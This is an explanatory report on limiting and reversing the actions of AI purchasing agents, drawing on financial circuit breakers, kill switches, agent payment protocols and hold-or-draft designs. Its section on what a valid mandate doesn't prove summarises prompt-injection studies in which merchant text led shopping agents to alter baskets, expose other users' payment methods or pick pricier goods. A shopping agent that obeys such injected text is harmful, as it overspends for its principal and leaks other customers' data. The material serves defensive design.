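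Several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached the router, but nothing compared the orders leaving it with those that had gone in. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the account to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff could watch the positions grow on a monitoring screen, but it gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

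Orders pass through the purchasing firm's gateway before they reach its MCP server, much as Knight's orders passed through its checks before they reached its router. If a fault in the server sent one approved order to Northside 50 times, the gateway would count only one. The firm therefore needs a second limit after the server, such as one on the account that pays.

Knight's failure also shows that a rule doesn't guarantee working controls. The market access rule was already in force, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After an earlier fault cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed the system involved but didn't review its protection against wrong orders more broadly.

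### Halting a whole market

Limits on each broker can't stop the market from falling when thousands of investors sell at once. Exchanges therefore also have circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large drop in a share index. US exchanges introduced them after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges raised the thresholds in 1998 after an unnecessary halt, and lowered them in 2012 after a crash that had not caused one.

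| Rule | First halt at | Further halts at | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, 1988 | 12% | 19% | no halt under these levels |
| US, January 1997 | 5.4% | 8.5% | two halts on one afternoon in October 1997, which closed the market early |
| US, 1998 | 10% | 20% and 30% | the "flash crash" of May 2010 stopped at about 9% and triggered nothing |
| US, 2012 | 7% | 13% and 20% | four 15-minute halts in March 2020 |
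| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | closed the market on two of the first four trading days |

The 1988 and 1997 rules set the triggers in index points, and the percentages are what those points equalled when the rules began. By October 1997 the index had risen so far that a fall of only 4.5% triggered the first halt. A spending limit fixed in dollars can likewise become more restrictive as prices or the firm's needs grow.

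The flash crash also led to controls on single stocks. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes "Limit Up-Limit Down", which the agency approved in May 2012 to prevent trades after a large, sudden move in a stock's price. Exchanges refuse trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, they pause trading in that stock for five minutes.

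One of these narrower halts can trigger others. On the morning of 24 August 2015, safeguards against a crash delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* links these delays to rapid falls in the funds' prices, which triggered 1,278 more halts. Halting one tool could similarly cause trouble for agents. If the firm blocked the tool that checks storeroom stock, an agent might find no record of paper there and order more.

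### What studies of circuit breakers found

The working group, made up of the exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the four halts of March 2020 worked as intended. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, and prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed. Futures took about a minute longer to stop, because staff at the CME exchange halted them by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during that minute.

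Markets also calm down without halts, however, and nobody can observe what would have happened on those four days without them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison designed to isolate the effect of the halts and concluded that they helped. It found that volatility rose just after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

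Critics suspect that a circuit breaker can also cause the fall it is meant to stop. Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, and their selling pushes the market closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model of a market. Chen and colleagues then tested the model on US share-index futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a trigger, and volatility rose faster the closer the market came.

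The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders instead held back just before the halts in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, because the index kept falling after the 7% halts but never reached 13%. This is weak evidence, since it doesn't show whether selling sped up on the way to 7%. The evidence for the magnet effect has a weakness too, because a market usually approaches a trigger on a day of bad news, when volatility would rise anyway. Both groups that found no effect represent the exchanges that run the breakers.

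China's stock market circuit breaker is harder to defend. A 5% fall on 4 January 2016 halted trading for 15 minutes at 1:12 p.m., according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*. Prices fell further when trading resumed, and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On 7 January, DW reports, the index reached the 7% trigger for closing the market only one minute after the first halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that day. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman attributes most of the slump to other causes but concedes that the breaker did more harm than good.

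Analysts thought that the two triggers were too low and too close together, as the US industry had also concluded after 1997. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a Bank of Finland research institute, notes that the breaker would have halted trading 20 times the previous summer. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts slowed the market's adjustment to new prices and added to volatility. Another study of that collapse, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), found that prices were drawn more strongly towards the limits on single stocks when a market-wide halt was near. By one measure the pull grew sixfold, though the data came from only a small group of stocks.

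Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that regulators should set wider triggers in markets that normally move more, and look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a separate model that triggering halts based on volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect.

### What carries over to agents

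China's regulator could have found the 20 halts in advance by applying the rule to past prices. A firm can likewise test a new limit against its own records before switching it on. If a proposed ceiling would have stopped the purchasing agent in 20 of the last 50 weeks, and all the orders in those weeks were legitimate, the ceiling is too low.

The magnet effect occurs only when traders know that a halt is near and would lose by waiting. An agent that buys printer paper loses little by waiting a day. Agents competing for concert tickets might hurry before a halt, and so might sub-agents that share one budget and can see how much is left. The financial studies cover only stock markets, so it is unknown whether agents would behave this way. Giving each sub-agent its own allowance removes the reason to hurry.

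Exchanges also have three advantages that operators of agent-facing interfaces lack. One is a common price. When the S&P 500 falls 7%, every exchange knows at the same moment that the trigger has been reached, but firms have no single number for detecting that purchasing agents are misbehaving. A firm can watch for an unusual number of refused orders, new delivery addresses or spending far above normal, but each of these can have an innocent cause.

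The many US exchanges halt trading together under common rules and so act as one venue, but a purchasing agent that Northside blocks can go to another supplier. Chan suggests "circuit breaker" protocols that would temporarily restrict what agents can do in an emergency. He points out that the SEC standardised market halts only after the 1987 crash, and that competition between companies may make them less willing to cooperate voluntarily.

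Finally, exchanges deal with licensed members. A regulator can inspect a broker, fine it or end its access. But an agent's operator may need only an e-mail address to open an account, and may open another after losing the first.

### False alarms

An automatic halt needs a very low false-alarm rate if serious failures are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and on any given day each has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm and a 1 in 10,000 chance of running out of control. Even if the alarm catches every real case, the company will get about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every ten days. Only about 1% of the halts will be justified, and staff will soon learn to restart agents without investigating.

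The company can reserve full halts for strong evidence of a problem. For weaker signs, the gateway could shrink the token bucket, require approval for every order, or let the agent read but not buy. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a manager's time. How readily the company should halt an agent depends on what the agent does, because a day without new paper is a nuisance, but a hospital may not be able to wait a day for medicines.

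Attackers can also cause false alarms. If ten refused orders in an hour halt the agent, anyone who can plant text on a supplier's page can try to provoke ten refusals and stop the firm from buying anything.

### Who may stop an agent

Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight* (2020) lists the SEC, the futures regulator, FINRA and the exchanges themselves as bodies that can suspend trading in US financial markets in an emergency. Several parties can stop the purchasing agent too, but each can stop only part of what it does. The firm can close its gateway, but the agent can still place orders in a browser. AgentCo can shut down the agent, but that doesn't stop a thief who has a copy of the firm's key. Northside can refuse the firm's orders, while the other two suppliers still accept them. The bank can block payments, though a supplier that sells on account may already have shipped the goods.

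Besides ending the agent's program, a kill switch should therefore revoke the agent's keys and those of its sub-agents, cancel queued orders and notify the suppliers. Zhu and colleagues require revocation to take effect immediately on every part of the gateway, and recommend a switch that cuts off a whole application at once. Services that don't check tokens with the issuer will keep accepting revoked ones until they expire, so short token lifetimes make a halt faster.

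The firm should let more people stop the agent than restart it. A mistaken halt usually does less harm than a runaway agent, so the firm might let any employee on duty press the switch, but could require two people who have read the logs to approve a restart. The agent must not hold any credential that can lift the halt. The firm also has to test the switch before an emergency. US exchanges and the operators of their data feeds test the market-wide circuit breaker four times a year, and the working group recommended that every designated trading firm take part at least once a year.

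### Starting again

Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and made the losses worse. Removing the newest code seemed reasonable, but the old code was the cause. A firm with a faulty agent should cut off the agent's access before looking for the cause.

After a halt, exchanges reopen each stock with an auction, in which they collect orders and match them at a single price. In March 2020 every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. There was some confusion in the first of those halts because exchanges handled the submission and cancellation of orders differently. Index futures now reopen five minutes before shares do, so that investors have a recent price to go by.

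A service that halts agents should tell them in advance whether it will hold their requests or discard them. Discarding is usually safer for purchases, because after a day's halt the price may have changed or an employee may have already bought the item. The agent can then place a new order if one is still needed. If the service holds requests and releases them all at once, it may overload itself again.

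The purchasing firm could restart its agent in stages. It would issue new keys, let the agent read prices for an hour, and then allow one order at a time with a manager's approval before restoring the normal rate limit. Spending from before the halt should still count towards the weekly ceiling, because otherwise each restart would give a faulty agent another $1,000 to spend.

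## Payment systems that enforce an agent's instructions

A gateway can count only the orders that pass through it, so the firm also needs a limit on the account it pays from. If the firm pays by card, several companies handle each payment, and any of them can refuse it.

### Who can refuse a card payment

Suppose the manager asks for printer toner, and the agent finds a set of cartridges at Northside for $180. The firm is the cardholder, and the bank that gave it the card is the issuer. Northside is the merchant, and its acquirer is the bank or payment company that collects card payments for it. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects acquirers to issuers and sets the rules both must follow.

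Northside sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, often through a separate payment processor. The acquirer passes the request through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks the card and the available credit, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines, usually within seconds. Approval, or authorisation, reserves the $180 for Northside, and the money moves later.

| Party | Why it might refuse the toner order | What it usually can't see |
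| --- | --- | --- |
| Cardholder | the manager doesn't want the toner | the offers the agent passed over |
| Merchant | the toner is out of stock, or the buyer looks suspicious | the firm's spending limits |
| Acquirer | the payment resembles fraud | the firm's instructions to the agent |
| Network | the card number isn't valid for this use | the goods |
| Issuer | the order exceeds a limit on the card | the goods, and the firm's instructions |

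Many business card issuers already let a firm cap each purchase and the weekly total, and restrict which merchants can charge the card. On such a card, the $1,000 ceiling would cover all three suppliers, and it would still apply if the agent used a browser to get around the gateway. A firm that only wants to limit its losses could use these card controls alone.

But the issuer can't tell toner from gift cards, because it usually receives the merchant's name and the total but no list of goods. It also has no record of what the manager asked for. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information, and that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is drafting a framework for sharing it.

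### AP2: signed mandates

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply the missing record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. AP2 stores this authorisation in signed records called mandates. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has two kinds. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor, the credential provider (the company that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet provider) and sometimes the payment network.

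AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an order that a person approves directly. For the toner, it would go like this:

1. The agent fills a basket at Northside, and Northside signs a description of the goods and the price.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, which shows the manager the goods, the price and the card.
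3. The manager approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this order.
5. The agent gives Northside the token and the checkout mandate. Northside compares the mandate with the basket it signed.
6. Northside's processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and the request for authorisation goes to the issuer.
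7. If the issuer approves, Northside and its processor return signed receipts.

Any party can interrupt this by asking for further proof. With 3-D Secure, for example, the issuer asks the cardholder to confirm a purchase, often in a banking app.

A hash ties the two mandates together:

*h* = H(*basket signed by Northside*)

Both mandates contain *h*, so an attacker can't use the payment mandate for the toner to pay for a different basket. The payment mandate contains the hash rather than the basket, so the credential provider doesn't see the goods. The provider could still try to guess them by hashing likely baskets. To prevent this, AP2 requires Northside to use a signature method that gives a different result each time it signs the same basket.

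### Mandates for an absent manager

The manager can also approve limits in advance, in what AP2 calls open mandates, which name the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and presents both sets. Whoever checks them must confirm that the order fits the limits.

The constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* can easily express two of the firm's rules. A list of allowed payees can name the three suppliers, and an amount range can cap each order at $200. The weekly ceiling is harder because AP2's budget constraint sets one total for the life of the mandate. AP2 has a "weekly" recurrence setting, but it makes the agent wait about a week between payments. To enforce the ceiling, the firm would have to allow payments on demand, set a budget of $1,000, and issue a new mandate every week.

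Developers also need to be careful with units. AP2 specifies the amount range in whole cents, though one of its examples shows 100.50. It states no unit for the budget and gives 1000.00 as an example. If the firm writes 100000 to mean cents and the credential provider interprets it as dollars, the agent gets a budget of $100,000 instead of $1,000.

Someone also has to keep the running total, and the credential provider is the obvious choice because the three suppliers may use different processors. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But the protocol treats agents as potential attackers, so the credential provider has to check for reuse itself rather than rely on the agent to follow that rule.

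Limits on the goods have a different weakness, because the merchant enforces them. The firm can list acceptable products in the open checkout mandate, and Northside must reject a basket that doesn't match. But Northside profits from the sale, and the credential provider can't check whether it enforced the list without seeing the basket. In version 0.2, such a list also can't cover several orders, so a manager who wants to restrict the goods has to sign a new mandate for each order. This removes much of the benefit of letting the agent work alone.

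AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign a mandate with its own key, instead of the manager signing it, if the parties checking the mandate trust that company. AgentCo's signature then shows only that AgentCo reported the manager's approval.

Few shops can use these systems yet. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes mandates as an optional extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping protocol for agents. The August 2026 version activates them only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) reports finding no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) cites estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce by 2030.

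### Tokens for one merchant and one amount

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which has a simpler way to limit a payment. When the manager confirms the toner order, the agent's platform sends the card details to Northside's payment provider with an "allowance". The provider stores the card and returns a token, which the platform gives to Northside. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* lists the fields of the allowance:

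| Field | Value for the toner |
| --- | --- |
| reason | one_time |
| maximum amount | 18000 |
| currency | usd |
| merchant | Northside |
| checkout session | the ID of this basket |
| expires | 15 minutes from now |

A thief who copies the token can't spend it at another shop, and Northside can't charge it twice. The payment provider enforces these limits.

The buyer doesn't sign anything. The platform identifies itself with an API key, and a signature on the request is optional, so the payment provider has to trust the platform that the manager agreed. The token contains the basket's ID but no hash of its contents, so it would still work if the contents changed and the total stayed within $180. The only reason the protocol supports so far is "one_time", so a token can't include a weekly budget. The platform would have to add up the orders itself before requesting each token.

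Some large payment companies support these tokens. Adyen ties each one to a single merchant account and checkout session. Worldpay's *ACP delegate token* works only for card payments by customers without a stored account and doesn't support 3-D Secure, so the issuer can decline the toner order but can't ask the manager to confirm it.

### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It builds on network tokens, the substitute card numbers that phones already use for contactless payments. Only the network can match a token to the real card. Agent Pay gives each registered agent its own token. Each payment includes a one-time cryptographic code, which Mastercard checks before passing the request to the card's issuer. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also identifies agents to shops.

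The issuer can therefore recognise the agent's purchases, and the firm can cancel the agent's token without replacing the card its employees use. The firm's limits on the card still apply. The one-time code shows that the payment came from the holder of the token, but not whether the manager wanted toner.

Mastercard has a separate framework, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work with AP2. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, describes Verifiable Intent as a way for users to authorise and control what agents do for them. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classifies it as evidence that can help settle disputes after a purchase but can't stop the purchase. In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, where a group chaired by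 members from Visa and Mastercard is to develop specifications for agents' payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

### x402: a price in the server's reply

Early web standards reserved a status code, 402 "Payment Required", that almost nobody used. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, built the x402 payment protocol on it in 2025. Suppose the purchasing agent needs a price comparison that costs two cents. It requests the page, and the server replies with status 402, the price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar). The agent then repeats the request with the signed transfer attached. The server, or a service working for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain. The server then returns the page.

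The signature covers the payer, the recipient, the amount, the period in which the transfer is valid, and a nonce. The blockchain rejects the transfer if the signature is wrong, the balance is too low or someone has already used the nonce. The blockchain has no record of what the server promised in return, so a dishonest server can take the two cents and send nothing. There is also no issuer to decline a suspicious payment. The wallet's software has to enforce any limits, or the firm can put no more than $1,000 a week into the wallet.

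x402 suits very small purchases, because a merchant typically pays a fixed fee of some tens of cents on an online card payment. AP2's documentation includes a sample that combines the two systems, with an open mandate setting limits on what an agent may pay through x402.

The firm's three rules therefore need different arrangements in each system:

| System | Three suppliers only | $200 an order | $1,000 a week |
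| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer's controls on a card | if the issuer offers merchant lists | yes | yes |
| AP2 | list of payees | amount range | a new $1,000 mandate each week |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | one merchant per token | maximum amount | the platform has to count |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | through the issuer's controls | through the issuer's controls | through the issuer's controls |
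| x402 | the wallet has to check | the wallet has to check | load $1,000 a week |

### APEX: adding budgets to a 402 flow

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) implements a version of the 402 flow that has spending limits and does not use cryptocurrency. Its payments are modelled on UPI, India's system for instant bank transfers. The server answers an unpaid request with status 402, a price, a reference number and a payment link. The agent then sends a payment request to a program that refuses any payment above $10, or any that would take the day's total above $100. If the program allows the payment, the agent gets a token containing the reference number, the amount and an expiry time, protected by a keyed hash. The server accepts each token only once.

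The experiment compared three versions (free access, payment without limits, and payment with limits) in six scenarios, each run twice. With limits, the system blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a token and all 20 forged tokens. Total spending was $400, compared with $550 without limits.

The $150 saving depends mostly on how many requests the team chose to send. Each request cost $10, so the $100 daily limit blocked everything after the tenth request in a run, and longer runs would have produced a larger saving. The limit also blocked half of the requests in the "normal" scenario, in which nothing had gone wrong, so it was too low for that workload. The paper's 52.8% success rate for the version with limits is the simple average of the six scenarios, two of which consisted of attacks that should fail.

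The timing and expiry results also need careful interpretation. In the normal scenario, requests took an average of 86.9 milliseconds with payment and limits, compared with 8.0 across all scenarios with free access. But half of the requests with payment and limits were quick refusals, so the 107.4 milliseconds for payment without limits is a better guide to how long a purchase takes. The expiry test didn't check whether the server rejects expired tokens, because it used tokens after about two seconds and they were valid for 300.

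APEX is a prototype that runs on one machine with simulated bank transfers, and a real service would have to change parts of it. The caller selects the test mode in each request, so an agent could ask for the mode with free access. The ledger doesn't record who paid, so all callers share the $100 budget. Even with a separate budget for each caller, the limit would cover only one seller, which is also the weakness of a weekly ceiling that each supplier enforces separately. Dakota, a payment company, guards against this by requiring anyone who adds a payee to an agent's mandate to also set a ceiling on the total. Otherwise, each new payee would come with a new budget.

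### What a valid mandate doesn't prove

A valid mandate proves that someone with an accepted key approved a basket or a set of limits, and that nobody altered the record afterwards. Google's documentation presents mandates as proof of what the user intended, but a mandate can be valid even if the agent misunderstood the user or the user had inaccurate information.

Researchers have exploited this gap without breaking any signatures. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), hidden instructions in product text changed an AP2 shopping agent's product rankings in every trial, and a malicious user obtained another customer's data in 20% of trials. The test was small, with ten trials of one shopping task on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

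Louck and colleagues ran a larger one. They wrote 1,544 scenarios and tested three kinds of attack on the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

| What the merchant's text does | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| tells the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| tells the agent to alter the basket | 56% |
| makes a false claim about stock or a product's history | 73.3% |

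No mandate can prevent the lookup, because it happens before there is a basket to sign. The false claim is difficult to defend against because it contains no instruction for a model to recognise and refuse. Suppose Northside sells suitable toner at $145 and $180, but falsely says that the cheaper one is out of stock. The agent chooses the $180 toner, the manager approves it, and every signature is valid. The trusted surface has shown the manager exactly what the agent is buying, but not the cheaper toner it rejected.

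This attack worked on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another company, so training can evidently help. But Louck and colleagues found no sign that buyers could use price, vendor or general capability to predict which models would resist.

AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible," and the protocol relies on constraints to limit the damage. In the toner example, the $200 cap limits the overcharge to $55. That protection disappears if a developer leaves the constraints out, as in one of the two sample agents in version 0.2. The only safeguard in that sample is that a person confirms each basket.

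The team's proposed defence, A-VIP, mostly checks the transaction and not the merchant's text. It stops the agent from naming another user in a payment lookup, and it compares every line of the basket with the listing the agent saw. These checks blocked the first two attacks in the table without any false alarms. The false claim leaves no mismatch to detect, so A-VIP asks the user about spending that the original request didn't authorise. If the manager had written "toner, up to $150", A-VIP would ask about the $180 order but not about a $145 one.

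Aviv and colleagues looked for weaknesses across the whole protocol. Even assuming that the cryptography worked, they catalogued 48 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one AP2 configuration. Five demonstrations on their own test system covered all eight. These show that the attacks are possible, but nobody knows how common they would be because there is no public deployment to study. As in the other two papers, they conclude that an attacker who can influence what the agent reads before anyone signs doesn't need to forge a mandate.

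### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the issuer as parties who might be accountable for a mistaken purchase, but doesn't say which of them is. The protocol's stated aim is to supply evidence that payment networks can use to develop liability rules, and its specification leaves dispute handling out of scope.

The signed records are most useful when a company has skipped a check. If the firm's mandate caps orders at $200 and the credential provider issues a token for $450, the records show which company failed to apply the limit. AP2 makes that company responsible for checking, but its liability for the loss has to come from a contract or network rule.

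When the agent orders toner for the wrong printer, the records support Northside instead. They show that the firm authorised the agent and that the order met every condition. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but the cap applies only when the person using the card had no authority to do so. Most US states also have a law, dating from 1999, that allows automated programs to form binding contracts without human review. The firm would probably have to return the toner under Northside's ordinary policy or seek compensation under its contract with AgentCo. A court might decide differently if the agent had plainly exceeded its instructions.

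If Northside lied about its stock, the firm may have a claim for misrepresentation, but the mandates don't contain the product page, so the firm needs its own copy of what the agent read. If the trusted surface displayed $145 and signed for $180, whoever runs the surface is at fault. If AgentCo runs both the agent and the surface and signs with its own key, the mandate is AgentCo's own account of what it did.

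The Agentic Commerce Protocol leaves more of the cost with merchants. Its *Delegated Payment Spec* states that OpenAI is not the seller, and that the merchant and its payment provider remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks (reversals that a cardholder requests through the card issuer). Northside may therefore have to bear the cost of errors by an agent it didn't choose, which gives it some reason to refuse unfamiliar agents or ask for confirmation more often. AP2 lets a merchant ask for confirmation by returning an error that brings the buyer back to approve the final basket.

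### Agents that pay each other

Some purchases are too small and frequent for a person to approve individually. The purchasing agent might pay another company's agent two cents for each price comparison, and that agent might pay a third agent for the underlying data. Mastercard also has a product for such payments, Agent Pay for Machines. Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) presented a demonstration of it in October 2026.

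When there is no person to confirm a doubtful payment, the issuer can only approve or decline it. Hundreds of identical charges in an hour would suggest fraud on an employee's card but may be normal for an agent that pays for each query. The firm then has to rely mostly on its own limits to prevent overspending, and a cap on each payment helps very little. If a fault makes the agent buy ten comparisons a second, every payment is far below the $200 cap, but the agent spends $720 an hour and reaches the weekly ceiling in about 83 minutes.

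Signed mandates help only partly. An open payment mandate with a budget can authorise many small payments, but AP2 version 0.2 does not cover how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another. If the purchasing agent pays a research agent, and the research agent pays for data from its own account, the firm's mandate covers only the first payment. The data seller cannot check whether the firm would have wanted the purchase.

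Disputes are also a poor remedy, since no one will contest a two-cent charge, and a seller could deliver worthless data to thousands of agents before any buyer noticed. The buying agent can check a few answers against another source before it pays for more. The firm can also give each agent a small prepaid balance for these purchases. With a $20 balance, the faulty agent would run out of money after 100 seconds, even if no fraud system detected a problem.

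## Delaying, cancelling and undoing an agent's actions

A $20 balance caps what a faulty agent can waste, but it doesn't recover money the agent has already spent. For larger purchases, the firm will also want time to stop a bad order before it takes effect and a way to reverse one that has gone through. Whether it can do either depends on the action and on what the service's developers have built.

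### Which actions a firm can reverse

| What the firm can do | Example | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| preview the action | the agent asks what an order would cost without placing it | nothing |
| hold it | Northside accepts a toner order but waits a day before shipping | a later delivery |
| restore a saved state | the agent overwrites the list of delivery sites, and the firm reloads yesterday's copy | nothing, if nobody has used the wrong list |
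| offset it with a compensating action | the agent buys toner for the wrong printer, and the firm returns it | postage, and some days without toner |
| only pay for the harm | the agent e-mails Northside's confidential discount to a rival supplier | the rival knows the discount |

The firm can delete its own copy of that e-mail and ask the rival to do the same, but the rival has already read the number. A leaked password is a little easier to deal with because the firm can change it, though it can't take back anything a thief has read in the meantime.

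Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five similar classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They call an action restorable only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the principal must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup of the delivery list meets the first condition, but the third fails if Northside has already shipped paper to a wrong address.

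They labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers this way. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in the irreversible class and only 31 in the restorable one. The labels are drafts written with AI help. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148, again with AI suggestions, and moved 67 to a higher class and six to a lower one, so the drafts may understate how hard the actions are to undo. MCP's own annotations can't replace such labels, because none of them can mark an action as reversible at a known cost.

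### Dry runs and drafts

A dry run checks a request and reports what it would do without doing it. Some cloud services already offer dry runs to engineers. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that services also use them to show people what an agent's proposed action would do before those people approve it. For the toner, a dry run could return the price, the delivery date and what would be left of the weekly budget.

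The preview is useful only if the agent then places the same order, and a language model may write a slightly different request the second time. OpenPort, the gateway design by Zhu and colleagues, guards against this with a hash:

*h* = H(*tool* ‖ *arguments* ‖ *predicted impact*)

The agent receives *h* with the preview and has to send it with the real request. If the firm's policy requires a preview, the gateway recomputes the hash and refuses to execute a request that doesn't match.

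By default, OpenPort also turns every permitted write request into a draft:

1. The agent asks for a preview and receives the predicted impact and *h*.
2. It requests the order. The gateway saves a draft, and nothing reaches Northside.
3. The manager opens the draft in a separate administrative interface and approves or rejects it.
4. If the manager approves, the gateway places the order and records the outcome. Otherwise it cancels the draft.

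The agent's own credentials can't approve a high-risk draft, so a hijacked agent can fill the manager's queue with gift-card orders but can't release them. Requiring a "confirm=true" argument is weaker protection, because a model can often supply it by itself. The firm can let the agent execute some actions directly, but that permission has to expire. If a direct request arrives after the expiry date or lacks a required safeguard, the gateway saves it as a draft.

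The tests released with version 0.1.0 cover drafts and approval. They don't yet cover two other safeguards in the design, which recognise repeated requests and recheck conditions before execution. The sample software also has only a minimal login for administrators. A firm would have to replace it, because separating the agent's role from the manager's gives little protection if the agent can log in as the manager.

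### How long to hold an order

A draft goes out only after someone approves it, while a held order goes out unless someone cancels it in time. A hold takes less of the manager's attention, but it helps only if somebody notices the mistake.

Suppose the time until someone notices a bad order is exponentially distributed with a mean of *m* hours. This means the chance of noticing it in the next hour is the same however long the order has been waiting. A hold of *h* hours then catches this share of bad orders:

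*share caught* = 1 − e^(−*h*/*m*)

If *m* is 12 hours, a 24-hour hold catches 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. A second day adds much less, raising this to 98%.

Each extra hour also delays all the good orders. Let *p* be the share of orders that are bad, *L* the loss from a bad order that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of delaying one order by an hour. The expected cost per order is

*cost* = *pL* e^(−*h*/*m*) + *ch*

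This is lowest when *h* = *m* ln(*pL*/*cm*), provided *pL* is greater than *cm*. Otherwise, any hold costs more than it saves.

In the earlier example, two of the agent's 40 weekly orders were bad, so *p* is 5%. If an uncaught bad order costs $150 and an hour's delay costs 10 cents, the best hold is 12 × ln(7.50/1.20), or about 22 hours. That hold cuts the expected cost from $7.50 an order to $3.40. But if the office has run out of toner and each hour without it costs $1, the best hold is zero. The firm could hold routine orders overnight and send urgent ones to the manager for approval.

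The formula is accurate only if someone would eventually notice every mistake. If people would notice only 60% of them before the toner is in use, the 24-hour hold catches about 52%. The formula also requires that people are always looking. A 24-hour hold on an order from Friday evening ends on Saturday evening, before anyone is back in the office, so the firm should count working hours. The notice about the held order has to reach the manager by a route the agent can't interfere with. If the agent can delete messages from the manager's inbox, an injected instruction can make it delete the notice.

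### Checking again before the order goes out

The price or the firm's needs may change while an order waits. OpenPort has an optional safeguard called a state witness. When the agent asks for the preview, the gateway hashes the relevant facts, such as the price and the amount of paper in the storeroom. Just before placing the order, the gateway looks them up and hashes them again. If the hashes differ, it refuses the order, and the agent has to get a new preview and approval. Chen's single-action tokens use the same idea.

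The firm has to choose which facts to include. If it includes Northside's exact stock count, almost every draft will be out of date by morning and the manager will have to approve it twice. If it leaves out the storeroom, it may buy paper it already has. The price could still change between the check and the order, which is another reason to put a maximum price in the order itself.

### Retrying without ordering twice

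Before the firm can cancel or repeat an order, it needs to know whether the order went through. If the connection breaks after the agent sends the order, the agent can't tell whether Northside never received it or only the confirmation got lost. If the agent orders again, it may buy the toner twice, and if it gives up, the office may be left without any.

An idempotency key solves this if the service supports it. The agent's application gives each intended order a unique label, such as "toner-0412", and sends it with the request. Northside stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, Northside returns the stored result without placing another order. If the first request never arrived, the second one places the order, so the firm gets one set of toner either way.

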